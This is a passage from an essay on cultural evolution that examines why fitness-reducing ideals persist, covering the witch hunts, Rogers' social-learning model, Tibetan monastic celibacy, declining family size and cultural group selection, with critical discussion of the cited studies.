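Richerson and Boyd treat the Amish and the Hutterites as exceptions that support their account. Both groups are fairly wealthy and still have large families, and their customs limit the influence of outside professionals. This is suggestive, but the groups differ from their neighbours in many other ways, including what their religion teaches about children. There are also rival explanations for small families. Collins points out that economists usually describe parents as rationally trading the number of children against what they can spend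 on each, and many evolutionary psychologists think that drives which used to raise fitness no longer do so in modern conditions. Data on grandchildren are needed to tell whether small families lower fitness in the long run.

### An idea that benefits nobody

The surgeon with one child has lost some genetic fitness, but she may have the life she wants. Boudry and Hofhuis therefore refuse to call culture parasitic just because it lowers biological fitness. A better candidate for the label would be an idea that spreads while harming both its holders, by their own standards, and their communities.

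Hofhuis and Boudry (2019) argue in *‘Viral’ Hunts?* that the European witch persecutions were such a case. Between about 1430 and 1750, courts and mobs killed tens of thousands of people for a crime that nobody could have committed. Fear of harmful magic was much older, but in the fifteenth century people in the western Alps began to combine it with the beliefs that witches made a pact with the Devil, flew by night to secret gatherings called sabbats, and were so hard to detect that courts could set aside the normal limits on torture. This combination then spread across Europe.

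Together, these beliefs led to more trials. After a hailstorm or the death of a cow, villagers suspected a neighbour with a bad reputation. Interrogators tortured her until she confessed. Since witches supposedly flew to sabbats, the interrogators also demanded the names of others she had seen there, who might live many miles away. Each of them could then face the same questions.

Around 1590 this process got out of control in and around the German city of Trier. In earlier trials, interrogators had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names, but one suspect there named 60. As with recruitment, if each suspect names 20 people, a hunt grows as long as more than one in 20 of them names others under torture. With 60 names, the threshold falls to one in 60. The victims at Trier included Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials himself. Hundreds of people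 were burned, and the city's reputation suffered badly.

The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought that the witch-hunting system was "too well designed" to lack a purpose, and suggested that the rich had used witches to distract the poor. Other scholars proposed that the real beneficiaries were the church, men, city elites, greedy officials, or communities that needed a scapegoat. Hofhuis and Boudry reply that the documents show frightened people trying to stop witches, with no sign of a hidden plan. The pattern of victims and accusers doesn't fit such a plan either. About a quarter of the victims were men, women often made the accusations, and Catholics hunted Catholics. Trials were expensive, and the persecutors rarely got the victims' property. Panics also made social tensions worse rather than easing them.

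Hofhuis and Boudry argue that nobody designed the system. Some versions of the belief happened to produce larger witch hunts, which made those versions better known, and their features accumulated over generations. The philosopher Mary Midgley had used the same persecutions to argue that memes explain nothing, and that historians should look at what people thought and felt. Hofhuis and Boudry agree that the fear was genuine. It explains why judges had people burned, but not why this particular set of beliefs came together and lasted for three centuries.

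The argument for selection rests largely on eliminating the alternatives, which is its weak point. A judge who sincerely believed in a secret network of witches had good reason to ask for names, so frightened people may have worked out some of the apparent design themselves, which would be guided variation rather than selection. The selection account would be more convincing if regions that believed in sabbats and night flight had larger hunts than regions that feared only harmful magic, and if those beliefs then spread further because of the hunts. Even so, it is hard to see whose interests the persecutions served, so it is less safe to assume that a long-lived ideal must be good for somebody.

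### Do genes keep culture on a leash?

An objection to all of these examples is that genes build the brains that do the learning. If some people readily accept ideas that lead them to have fewer children, and others resist, the genes of those who resist should spread until hardly anyone accepts such ideas. Charles Lumsden and the biologist E. O. Wilson compared genes' control over culture to a leash. In Walker's *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, an interview with both men, Richerson credits Wilson with the idea that culture puts pressure on genes to steer culture towards genetic fitness.

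Boyd and Richerson call a closely related view the "argument from natural origins". As Rogers (1988) states it in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture if behaviour learned from others tended to reduce fitness. Learned behaviour should therefore tend to increase fitness, and a researcher can predict it without studying how people learned it. The argument clearly has some merit. Lust and the desire for children work against celibacy, and they are probably one reason monks are a minority everywhere.

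Rogers tested the argument on an imaginary animal, the snerdwump. Snerdwumps live in an environment with two possible states, each with a different right behaviour. The right behaviour adds $b$ to fitness, and the wrong one subtracts $b$. In each generation, the environment is reshuffled with probability $u$, after which either state is equally likely. Some snerdwumps always find out the current state for themselves, which lowers their fitness by $bc$, so their net gain is $b(1-c)$. The others copy a random member of the previous generation.

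A copied behaviour goes back, perhaps through several imitators, to an animal that discovered it directly. It is useful on average only if no reshuffling has happened since then. If *q* is the share of imitators and copying is free, an imitator's average gain is

$$\frac{b(1-q)(1-u)}{1-q(1-u)}$$

If *b* is 1, *c* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.2, animals that learn for themselves gain 0.5. A rare imitator gains almost 0.8, because it gets fairly recent information and avoids *c*, so imitation spreads. As it spreads, more animals copy other imitators and the information gets older. When three quarters of the population are imitators, they also gain only 0.5, and imitation stops spreading.

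The population has evolved a capacity for culture, but its average fitness is the same as when nobody copied anyone. Selection can therefore produce social learning without making the population better adapted, so a premise of the argument from natural origins is false as a general rule. Human culture may still raise fitness for reasons Rogers left out, such as people improving what they copy.

Rogers concluded that genes constrain culture more tightly in some cases than in others. In his model, the correlation between behaviour and environment is $(1-c)/(1-u)$ when copying doesn't reduce fitness. With the numbers above it is 0.625, so a theory that ignored culture would still explain about 39 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The match is close when animals can check things for themselves with little loss of fitness, and poor when checking greatly reduces fitness and old information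 stays useful. Rogers expected people's food choices to match their environment closely and their hunting techniques to match it poorly.

Ideals are probably even harder to check than hunting techniques, since nobody can try both celibacy and parenthood and compare how many great-grandchildren each produces. But the model falls far short of explaining monastic celibacy. Snerdwumps choose whom to copy at random, so no behaviour can spread by being better at attracting imitators, and at equilibrium imitators are no less fit than anyone else. Rogers also warned that the model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, where success depends on what others do.

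### The price of being hard to fool

Selection has not produced people who copy only what is good for their genes. Boyd and Richerson argue in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* that such a filter would take too many resources. They compare it with taste, in which bitterness is a useful warning of poison, even though some poisons aren't bitter and some bitter plants are good food once cooked. A tongue that could analyze food like a chemist's laboratory would do much better, but it would take more resources than any animal could spare.

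Learning has the same problem, with a far wider range of things to judge. A young Aleut hunter can try one or two changes to his father's kayak, but he cannot test every combination of frame, joint and skin. He does best to copy the kayak almost exactly, including the parts he doesn't understand. It is even harder to judge whom to marry, or how to divide a life between work and family, because the results come late and depend on many other things. Boyd and Richerson argue that when people cannot tell which variant is best, selection favours relying on custom and distrusting one's own experience. People who learn this way will sometimes adopt harmful customs.

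Suppose, as an invented example, that a young person meets 100 customs, of which 95 each add 1 unit of fitness and five each subtract 3. Someone who accepts them all gains 80 units. A sceptic who rejects four of the harmful customs but also 20% of the useful ones gains only 73. A sharper sceptic who rejects the same four harmful customs but only 10% of the useful ones gains 82.5, which is better than accepting everything only if testing all 100 customs reduces fitness by less than 2.5 units.

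This explains why people accept some harmful ideas, but it is less convincing for harms that are large and easy to recognise. Learners could trust what they are taught about building kayaks and still resist ideas that would leave them childless. How quickly such resistance would evolve depends on how common the ideal is. Suppose a celibate order takes 1 per cent of each generation, and a gene makes its carriers immune to its appeal. Immunity raises average fertility by only about 1 per cent. In the simplest case, where each child inherits the gene from a single parent, the gene would take about 460 generations, or more than 11,000 years, to go from 1 per cent of the population to half. Even a slight disadvantage in learning useful things would stop its spread. If everyone without the gene instead adopted a norm that cut fertility by 30 per cent, the gene would need only about 13 generations.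 Rare vocations could therefore last a very long time before genetic resistance became common, while resistance to a norm that greatly reduces almost everyone's fertility should spread within centuries, provided that people differ genetically in how easily they accept it.

People can also resist an idea deliberately, without waiting for their genes to change. In *Not By Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd (2005) are not very hopeful about this. They call cultural evolution "a very big dog on the end of our leash" and point out that even Gandhi could not persuade Hindus to reform the caste system.

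Culture can also influence genetic evolution. In the interview with Walker, Richerson says that for hundreds of thousands of years or more, societies punished people who didn't cooperate, which made those people less likely to reproduce and changed human social psychology. If he is right, some of the genes that culture helped select may make people more willing to accept their group's demands, and that willingness could help a monastery as much as a hunting party.

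## Do celibacy and small families really reduce fitness?

A person who has few children, or none, has not necessarily lost inclusive fitness. A monk's brothers may raise more children because he does not compete with them for the family's property, and two well-educated children may eventually leave more descendants than five poor ones. Researchers have tested the first idea by counting the relatives of monks in western China, and the second by following Swedish families over four generations. The results suggest that a monk's celibacy may reduce his family's number of descendants little or not at all, while small families in rich countries leave fewer descendants.

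### Monks and their brothers

The best data on monks come from 21 villages in Gansu Province, where Amdo Tibetans farm and keep yaks and sheep. Until recently, parents there often sent a son aged 7 to 10 to the local monastery. They rarely sent the eldest, who usually inherited the household. A 2017 survey covered 530 households, with 268 living monks and only five nuns.

In *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022) used the survey's family trees to compare people with and without a monk in the family. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks. Fathers of monks had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other fathers, even though at least one of their sons had no children. The comparisons controlled for decade of birth, distance from the county capital and the number of yaks the household owned.

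Men with a monk brother had about as many children as only sons did. This suggests that a monk helps his brothers mainly by leaving them his share of the inheritance. If he also brought them money or useful connections, they should have had more children than only sons. Women with a monk brother had no more children than women whose brothers were all laymen. This is also consistent with the inheritance explanation, because property passes down the male line, but the comparison included only 174 women.

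### Parents and sons have different interests

Micheletti and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when celibacy would raise inclusive fitness, and whose. In the simplest version, a monk only stays out of the competition for wives. Celibacy then never raises the inclusive fitness of the person who decides on it, whoever that is, because the place the monk gives up can go to any man in the community, including unrelated men.

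In a second version, a monk also makes his own brothers more competitive, for example by leaving them a larger inheritance. Let *c* be the reproduction a monk gives up and *b* the advantage his brothers gain. Parents are equally related to all their sons, so a vow raises the parents' inclusive fitness whenever $b > c$. The son is more closely related to himself than to his brothers. For him, the condition can be written as

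$$b(r_{bro} - k) > c(1 - k)$$

where $r_{bro}$ is his relatedness to his brothers. The term *k* allows for the fact that his brothers' gains are partly at the expense of other relatives who live nearby. It is zero if all the young men move away before they marry.

For full brothers, $r_{bro}$ is one half, so even when *k* is zero the brothers must gain more than twice what the monk gives up. If *k* is 0.1, they must gain 2.25 times as much. So in some cases parents benefit genetically from sending a boy to the monastery, even though he would do better genetically by refusing. More sons will therefore become monks when parents decide than when sons choose for themselves.

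Monks remain a minority in the model even when parents decide. Having a monk brother is a large advantage when few men have one, but the advantage shrinks as more men do. A man who takes vows also gives up more as monks become more common, because he would have had fewer rivals.

Micheletti and colleagues model celibacy as if it were inherited genetically, though they think people most likely learn it from one another. They use the genetic calculation only to work out whose interests the practice serves.

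### Is the benefit large enough?

The model requires the brothers' gain to exceed the monk's loss, so showing that the brothers gain something is not enough. This is the main criticism of the study that von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023) make in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*. Suppose a family has two sons who would each have had the same number of children. If one becomes a monk and the other has 1.75 times as many children as he otherwise would, the parents have fewer grandchildren, 1.75 times one son's usual number instead of 2. With three sons, one of them a monk, the parents would have more, because the two lay sons would give them 3.5 times that number instead of 3. But few families in the area have three sons, because the government has limited them to three children since the late 1980s.

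The critics also objected to the comparison of grandfathers. Eldest sons rarely become monks, so a man usually needs at least two sons for one to become a monk, yet the comparison group included men with one son or none. Von Pein and his co-authors could not rerun the analysis because the published data left out several variables. The original team had withheld them to protect the villagers' identities, and agreed to run the requested tests itself.

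Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) replied in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*. Among 134 firstborn men with exactly one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as the others. They also pointed out that the two brothers would not have had equal numbers of children, since among men in the sample who had a brother and were not monks, firstborns averaged 1.08 children and younger brothers 0.45.

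By a rough calculation from these figures, if the younger of two sons becomes a monk, the elder has about 0.64 more children and the younger has 0.45 fewer, so the parents gain about 0.19 grandchildren. The monk is half as related to his brother's children as to his own, so his brother would need to have 0.90 more children to make up for the monk's loss. On these numbers, the vow raises the parents' inclusive fitness but lowers the monk's, as the model predicts.

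These numbers are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, though. Parents break even if the elder brother has about 1.42 times as many children, and the monk breaks even at about 1.83. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.12 to 2.27, includes both. The men in the sample were born between 1961 and 2000, so many had not finished having children by 2017. Younger brothers have had less time, so 0.45 probably understates what a monk gives up. If younger brothers eventually catch up with their elders, parents break even only at 2, as the critics assumed.

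The new test of grandfathers, restricted to 236 men with at least two sons, was also inconclusive. Fathers of monks had 1.14 times as many grandchildren as the other men, almost the same estimate as before, but the interval ran from 14 per cent fewer to 51 per cent more, which is too wide to rule out a modest loss. Micheletti and colleagues still take the lack of visible loss as a strong sign that the family makes up for the monk's lost reproduction.

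They add that their model predicts an advantage for monks' fathers only while the number of monks is still adjusting. Once it has settled, fathers with and without monk sons should do equally well. This is correct, but it makes the theory hard to refute with this kind of data, because only a clear disadvantage for monks' fathers would count against it.

Families that sent a son to a monastery may also have differed beforehand from those that did not, so the association may not be causal. Some parents were too poor to keep the boy, some wanted to keep a herd undivided, and some had been told by a lama to send a sick boy if he recovered. The survey recorded how many yaks a household owned in 2017, but not how many it owned when the boy left. A stronger test might compare younger sons who reached the usual age for entering while the government kept the monasteries closed, from 1958 until the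 late 1970s, with those who reached it just before or after. Even that would be difficult, because the same years brought famine and collective herding.

### Where monasteries appear

If families use monasteries to reduce competition over inheritance, celibacy should be more common in societies where siblings have more to compete over. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, tested this idea using ethnographic records of 352 societies and found evidence of lifelong religious celibacy in 51. Mace also co-authored the Gansu study, so the two teams were not entirely independent.

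The researchers expected more celibacy where families make large payments at marriage and where they pass down land. They expected less where men have several wives (polygyny) than where marriage is monogamous or women have several husbands (polyandry). They also expected more of the celibates to come from whichever sex is more expensive to marry off, meaning more monks where the groom's family pays and more nuns where the bride's family provides a dowry. The table gives the probability that each relationship runs in the predicted direction, with 50 per cent meaning no evidence either way.

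| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| Celibacy becomes more likely from polygyny through monogamy to polyandry | over 99% |
| Monks are more likely where the groom's family pays | 93% |
| Monks are more likely where sons inherit | 90% |
| Celibacy is more likely where families pass down land | 89% |
| Nuns are more likely under monogamy or polyandry | 88% |
| Monks are more likely under polygyny, among societies with celibates | 76% |
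| Nuns are more likely where the bride's family pays | 76% |
| Celibacy is more likely where marriage payments are large | 67% |

Only the first result, on celibacy, is firm. The odds of finding celibacy were about 3.4 times as high under polyandry as under polygyny, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.8 to 6.3, and most of the difference lay between polygyny and monogamy. The result for marriage payments overall is the weakest, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers looked only at Eurasia.

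Šaffa and colleagues found that religion explained about twice as much of the variation in whether a society had celibates as did shared ancestry, which they estimated from language. Most of the support for the predictions came from Buddhist and Christian societies. When they estimated the effect of marriage systems separately for each religion, it was weak and uncertain even in those two, and it was the opposite of what was predicted among Muslim and Hindu societies.

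This pattern raises a doubt about the firm result. Christianity brought both monasteries and a rule of monogamy to many of the places where it spread, so the two could occur together even if neither caused the other. The researchers assume that religion can affect celibacy but not marriage, which leaves out this possibility.

Some societies are exceptions. Many African societies have polygyny and payments from the groom's family but no monks, and high-caste Hindu families faced heavy dowries without sending daughters to convents. Šaffa and colleagues suggest that land was rarely scarce in much of Africa, and that some Indian families killed infant girls instead. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the data, so they still need testing.

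The records are limited, and the researchers treated a society as having no celibates if their search found no mention of any. Only 44 societies were available for comparing monks with nuns, and many of these had both. The researchers didn't measure competition between siblings or count anyone's children, so the study can show where celibate institutions occur but not whether they raise anyone's fitness.

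### What the monk gives up

For families like those in Gansu, celibacy may only appear to depart from genetic fitness. Parents seem to lose little fitness by sending a son to a monastery, and may gain some. The son probably does lose fitness, but his parents decide while he is too young to have much say. The vow can therefore persist because it suits his parents, even if it lowers his own inclusive fitness.

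This account involves both culture and family interest. Parents can send a son to a monastery only if a religious tradition provides one and their neighbours respect it. Micheletti and colleagues argue that people then adopt such practices when it suits their interests and drop or change them when it does not. This view fits the decline of monasticism in Thailand in the 1960s, after compulsory schooling and new jobs made sons less dependent on inheritance. The account does not require Tibetan parents to be thinking about grandchildren, and many of them say they want religious merit.

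The explanation is much less promising for adult converts. A man who joins a monastery at thirty against his parents' wishes, or a Shaker who gives up her property to the community, does not obviously leave more for brothers and sisters. Recruitment can sustain an ideal of celibacy even if the recruits' families don't benefit. Other processes could too, such as the trust people place in preachers who give up a great deal for their beliefs. In medieval and early modern Europe, families often used the church to avoid dividing their property, but Micheletti and colleagues note that no study there had shown that the relatives of celibates had more children. For most of the world's monks and nuns, there are no counts of relatives' children to test this with.

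### The fall in family size

Small families affect far more people than celibacy does. Over the past two centuries, families have become smaller in most of the world, a change known as the demographic transition. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes it as a fall from more than five children per mother to fewer than three. In most European countries, the transition began in the later nineteenth century and lasted until about 1970.

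Fertility fell as people became richer, which is the opposite of what biologists would expect from other animals. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that richer people in traditional societies often have more children, but that this relationship is frequently absent or reversed in populations that depend on markets.

The trade-off economists emphasise, between the number of children and what parents can spend on each, probably became sharper as economies modernised. Children on subsistence farms start helping with the work early, but in an economy that rewards skills, they need years of schooling before they earn anything. Parents who divide their money and time among five children may then leave all five at a disadvantage. Lawson (2010) found that mothers with low incomes and little education saw the greatest economic cost in going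 from one child to two. Beyond two, each additional child appeared most expensive for relatively wealthy and well-educated mothers.

This could explain why parents want fewer children, but it doesn't show that having fewer raises their fitness. Their fitness rises only if the advantages they give their children eventually lead to more descendants. If a couple have two children instead of four, each of the two must have more than twice as many children as each of the four would have had.

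### Do small families catch up?

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested whether small families reduce fitness, using records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. People who had few children had more socioeconomically successful descendants for up to four generations, and this advantage was largest in families that were already well off. But those descendants did not have enough additional children to make up for the smaller families they came from. The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) summarises the result as fewer long-term descendants in total.

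The first half of this result agrees with other research. Using the same Swedish cohort, Lawson, Makoli and Goodman (2013), in *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success*, note that people with many siblings tend to do worse at school and earn less as adults, and that the disadvantage seems to extend to their own descendants. Parents who limit their families are therefore right to think they are helping their children, but they don't end up with more descendants as a result.

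The effect of family size on fitness may have differed between periods. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* uses church registers covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and reports evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well they did. When many children die young or never marry, a mother who has fewer may leave almost as many descendants. In twentieth-century Sweden almost all children survived, so having more of them was a much surer way to leave more descendants.

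The Swedish study was observational, and couples who chose small families may have differed from others in ways that also affected their descendants' fertility. Four generations is also a short time in evolution. Even so, the loss of fitness seems to be real. Some researchers have suggested that rich, small families might survive rare disasters that wipe out large, poor ones. But Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reports that it has proved extremely difficult to create model conditions in which such families win out, and that no evidence so far showed them turning their wealth into greater reproductive success. Alvergne and Stevens (2021), in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, knew of no study of a low-fertility population that had found small families to be optimal for fitness.

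### Costs or copying?

Individuals' evolved drives could still cause a real loss of fitness without cultural selection. If people evolved to want status and successful children, parents in a modern economy might keep investing in a few children long after this stopped producing more grandchildren. In cultural accounts, people instead learn how many children to want from those around them, and they now want fewer because the people they learn from have changed. The previous section described one such account, in which people copy professionals who delay having children to advance their careers.

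Newson and colleagues proposed another explanation, which Colleran calls the loss of kin influence. People have a genetic interest in their relatives' children, so they may encourage relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage friends. In a village where most conversations are between relatives, this bias, together with natural selection, can keep the accepted family size high. When people move away for school and work, they hear less of this encouragement and have somewhat fewer children. Their smaller families then change what the next generation considers normal, so the number can keep falling even if nobody argues for small families.

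If this is right, women who have more contact with relatives should be slower to take up contraception. Alvergne and Stevens found little evidence that they are. In Tanzania, women with relatives on their mother's side nearby were more likely to use contraception, as were women with extended family ties in Thailand. In rural Gambia, the presence of relatives made no difference. These studies test the idea only partly, because women who use contraception do not always have small families. Some Gambian women use it to recover between births so that they can have more children later.

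*Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2014), a study of rural Poland, provides better evidence that the people around a woman affect how many children she has. It draws on interviews with 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town. The communities were close together, had the same religion and ethnic background, and were at a similar level of economic development. Women aged 45 and over had 3.8 children on average, but community averages ranged from about 3 to nearly 5.

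A woman's own education and her community's average education each reduced fertility. A woman whose education was one standard deviation above her community's average had about 13 per cent fewer children. An increase of one standard deviation in the community's average education was associated with 18 per cent fewer children, regardless of the woman's own education. After adjusting for individual differences, the researchers predicted 3.25 children for a woman in the least educated community and 1.64 for a woman in the most educated.

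Women without higher education had fewer children when more of their neighbours had been to university. If each woman had been responding only to her own circumstances, her neighbours' schooling should have made little difference. Competition might explain the result if the best-educated women had cut back most when surrounded by others like them, since they would have the most to gain from investing in their children, but the data did not show this. Family sizes were also more alike in the more educated communities, even where women's own education varied widely.

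The study counts against Newson's explanation for these differences. Women in more educated communities did not have a smaller share of relatives among their close contacts, but they had better-educated contacts, many of whom lived elsewhere. Colleran and colleagues suggest that women may have copied people they admired, followed the majority, or simply picked up whatever behaviour was most common around them.

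Even here, copying is not the only possible explanation. A less educated mother may decide to have two children because her neighbours' children have tutors and hers will have to compete with them for jobs. The researchers interviewed women in 2009 and 2010 but did not follow them as their communities changed, so the interviews can't show which change came first. The researchers allowed for wealth, farming and market involvement, but average education could still reflect something they did not measure, such as local school quality. Colleran acknowledges in a later review that it is often hard to tell whether a difference between communities is cultural or economic.

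In rural Ethiopia, where the transition was at an earlier stage, the evidence for copying was weaker. Alvergne's review with Stevens describes the results of a study she led there of when women first used modern contraception. The timing varied with the trade-offs women faced, and the first users already had many children for their age. Contraception spread more slowly than one would expect if women were imitating prestigious users. However, the researchers had only partial information about who knew whom, so they could have missed some copying.

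Colleran proposes that different processes matter at different stages, which would make the two studies easier to reconcile. The first people to limit their families may do so because children have become expensive or because they have other plans. Once enough people have done so, others can learn from their example. One of the models she reviews shows how schooling might speed this up. Parents pass on a preference for education to their children, education brings the children into contact with teachers, and the teachers pass on a preference for small families. The preference for small families can then spread faster than if children learned it only from their parents, even if the parents wanted only a good education for their children.

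The evidence suggests that couples who stop at one child do lose fitness, and for more than one reason. Rising costs probably help explain why people began to have fewer children, and the Polish data suggest that social learning helped spread the practice to people with less to gain from it. Neither study measured how much the women had thought about their decisions.

Colleran also describes how Kolk and colleagues modeled whether small families can last. In their model, if children reliably learn their parents' preferences, people who want large families eventually take over. Low fertility survives only if new ways of life that involve having few children keep appearing, so that many people grow up with different preferences from their parents.

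## Did competition between groups shape the large religions?

A Tibetan family may gain from sending a younger son to a monastery, but it did not create the monastery or the religion that honours him for entering it. Large religions also ask for things that do little for anyone's family, such as honesty towards strangers and, at times, death for the faith. One prominent explanation is that communities whose religions made such demands grew at the expense of their neighbours. If so, this competition favoured ideals that helped whole communities succeed, and such ideals can reduce a believer's inclusive fitness.

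### How selection among groups works

Cultural group selection is the spread of norms or institutions because the groups that have them outlast, conquer or absorb other groups, or because other groups imitate them. It can only start if groups have different norms, and such differences arise easily once people punish rule-breakers. If villagers shun anyone who skips the common harvest, turning up becomes the sensible choice, but shunning could enforce a pointless rule just as well. Neighbouring villages can therefore settle on different rules, some useful and some not. Vallinder points out that punishment can explain how a cooperative norm persists but not why people ended up with that norm instead of an equally burdensome one that helps nobody. Boyd and Richerson answer that groups with the useful norms outcompeted the others.

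Differences between groups must also survive migration. Suppose everyone in one village gives a tenth of the harvest to a common store, nobody in the next village does, and a tenth of each generation moves in each direction. If migrants and their children kept their old habits, the gap between the villages would shrink by a fifth every generation. After ten generations, only 11 of the original 100 percentage points would remain. Migration mixes genes in this way, which is one reason biologists doubt that selection among large groups has had much effect on them. But people can change their customs when they move. Captives of the Comanche, or their children, became Comanche within a generation or two, according to Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*. Differences also last because dialect and dress help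 newcomers see whom to copy, and because outsiders often find complicated institutions too hard to borrow.

Finally, the norms have to affect how well groups do. Richerson and colleagues describe three ways a useful norm can then spread. Groups that have it may outlast or defeat the others, members of less successful groups may copy it, or people may leave badly run groups for better ones. Copying depends on what outsiders can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of radios, which neighbouring gangs of lobstermen can copy because they see the antennas on the boats. They can't see a good bookkeeping system, so it might spread only because gangs without one fail. Outsiders can easily see a religion's fasts and processions, but trust among its members is harder to see and therefore harder to copy.

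### How often groups die out

*Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) used ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast the first of these processes could work. Among the Mae Enga, 18 per cent of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* gives a range across groups of 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7, although *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* puts the rate at 10 per cent. Most members of a defeated clan survived and joined relatives elsewhere. At such rates, a norm that benefits groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

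A simple calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose that only clans without the norm die out, and that offshoots of the surviving clans replace them. If 16.7 per cent of the clans without the norm disappear each generation, the norm takes about 600 years to spread from a tenth of all clans to nine tenths. At 10 per cent, it takes a little over 1,000 years. These figures are optimistic because clans with the norm also lose wars through bad luck or small numbers. If they die out half as often as the others, the 600-year estimate rises to about 1,150 years.

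This is fast enough to matter over the ten thousand years since farming began, but too slow to account for some religious change. Christianity grew from a small sect into the official religion of the Roman Empire in about 350 years, which did not require the empire's other communities to die out. Conversion and imitation must have produced much of this growth.

### Whether groups differ enough

Frequent competition is not sufficient, because selection among groups has to outweigh selection within them. Suppose that people who keep a demanding norm do worse than members of their own group who ignore it, by an amount *C*. A group in which everyone keeps the norm does better than one in which nobody does, by an amount *B*. Each kind of selection is stronger when it has more variation to act on. Let $F_{ST}$ be the share of all variation in the norm that lies between groups, which is 0 if the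 groups are alike and 1 if they have nothing in common. The rest lies within groups, so the norm spreads if $B F_{ST} > C(1-F_{ST})$, or

$$\frac{B}{C} > \frac{1-F_{ST}}{F_{ST}}$$

*Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compared this share for culture and for genes, using World Values Survey answers from people in neighbouring countries as the cultural data. Khan calculates from the median values, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, that a norm could spread if *B* were a little over 14 times *C*, whereas a gene with the same effects would need a ratio of more than 311. These ratios correspond to $F_{ST}$ values of about 0.066 for culture and 0.003 for genes.

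Modern countries may be a poor guide to the past. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that small ancestral populations may have differed more in their genes than neighbouring nations do now. Countries also have their own schools and laws, which help to keep them culturally distinct. Ethnic groups within one country can be much more alike, with differences between them accounting for only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in survey answers. Even at 2 per cent, the ratio has to exceed 49.

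Handley and Mathew (2020) asked 759 people from four herding peoples in northern Kenya about 49 norms in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*. These peoples raid one another for cattle and compete for water. Between the four ethnic groups, $F_{ST}$ ranged from 0.087 to 0.215, so *B* would need to be only about 4 to 11 times *C*. Between clans or territorial sections of the same people, it ranged from 0.002 to 0.058, so *B* would need to be at least 16 times *C*, and in some cases about 500 times.

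Clans in New Guinea often died out, but if they resembled the Kenyan clans, they differed too little from one another for the survivors to spread a costly norm. Turchin observes that larger groups there rarely disappeared, as shown by the more than 1,000 languages the island still has. He thinks that mountains and forest kept wars there small, and that selection among large groups was much stronger on open land such as the Eurasian steppe, where a few peoples repeatedly replaced or absorbed the rest.

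The Kenyan study also tested the prediction that, if competition between culturally distinct groups produced norms of cooperation, people should help those whose culture resembles their own. The researchers described situations such as meeting an injured stranger and asked what the person in the story should do. When $F_{ST}$ between that person's group and the stranger's rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant favoured cooperating nearly halved. Cultural difference was closely correlated with distance (0.93), which makes their effects hard to separate. However, differences in norms about raiding were less closely tied to distance, and they predicted cooperation best. The Rendille, unlike the general pattern, favoured helping the Samburu, a stronger neighbouring people, more than helping other Rendille clans. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have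 chosen this policy deliberately.

The formula may also be the wrong test for some religious practices. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) shows that when the payoff from a behaviour depends on how many others do it, larger differences between groups can hinder a trait that benefits the group. Monasticism may be such a case, since monks who live on gifts need neighbours who farm and marry.

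### Is it selection at all?

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the whole approach in his 2012 essay *The False Allure of Group Selection*. He argues that natural selection explains design because genes copy themselves with random errors and success is measured by the number of copies. A victorious empire gets bigger or richer but does not copy itself, and people usually invent its institutions on purpose, so calling its rise "selection" adds little to ordinary history. Pinker also doubts that people are built to sacrifice themselves for large groups, since armies have to conscript soldiers, pay them, threaten them and call them brothers.

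The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a rule designed on purpose can still spread or die out with the groups that follow it. To the second, Richerson and colleagues reply that cultural group selection does not need altruists, because it can favour reputations, rewards and punishments that make cooperation the better choice for each person. Among the Turkana of Kenya, cattle raids average 315 men, although no central authority sends them. A warrior who shows cowardice risks being beaten and fined by men of his own age.

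The anthropologist Nicolas Baumard, commenting on Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis* (2009), asked why anyone needs group selection if institutions can make selfish people cooperate. Defenders of group selection can answer that something must explain why so many groups have such institutions. But people may have designed them for their own benefit, as the Rendille elders perhaps did. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete, but concludes that people seem to evaluate and shape norms in their own interest instead of adopting them unquestioningly. To show that competition between groups spread a norm, one would need evidence that groups with the norm grew because they had it.

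### Watchful gods

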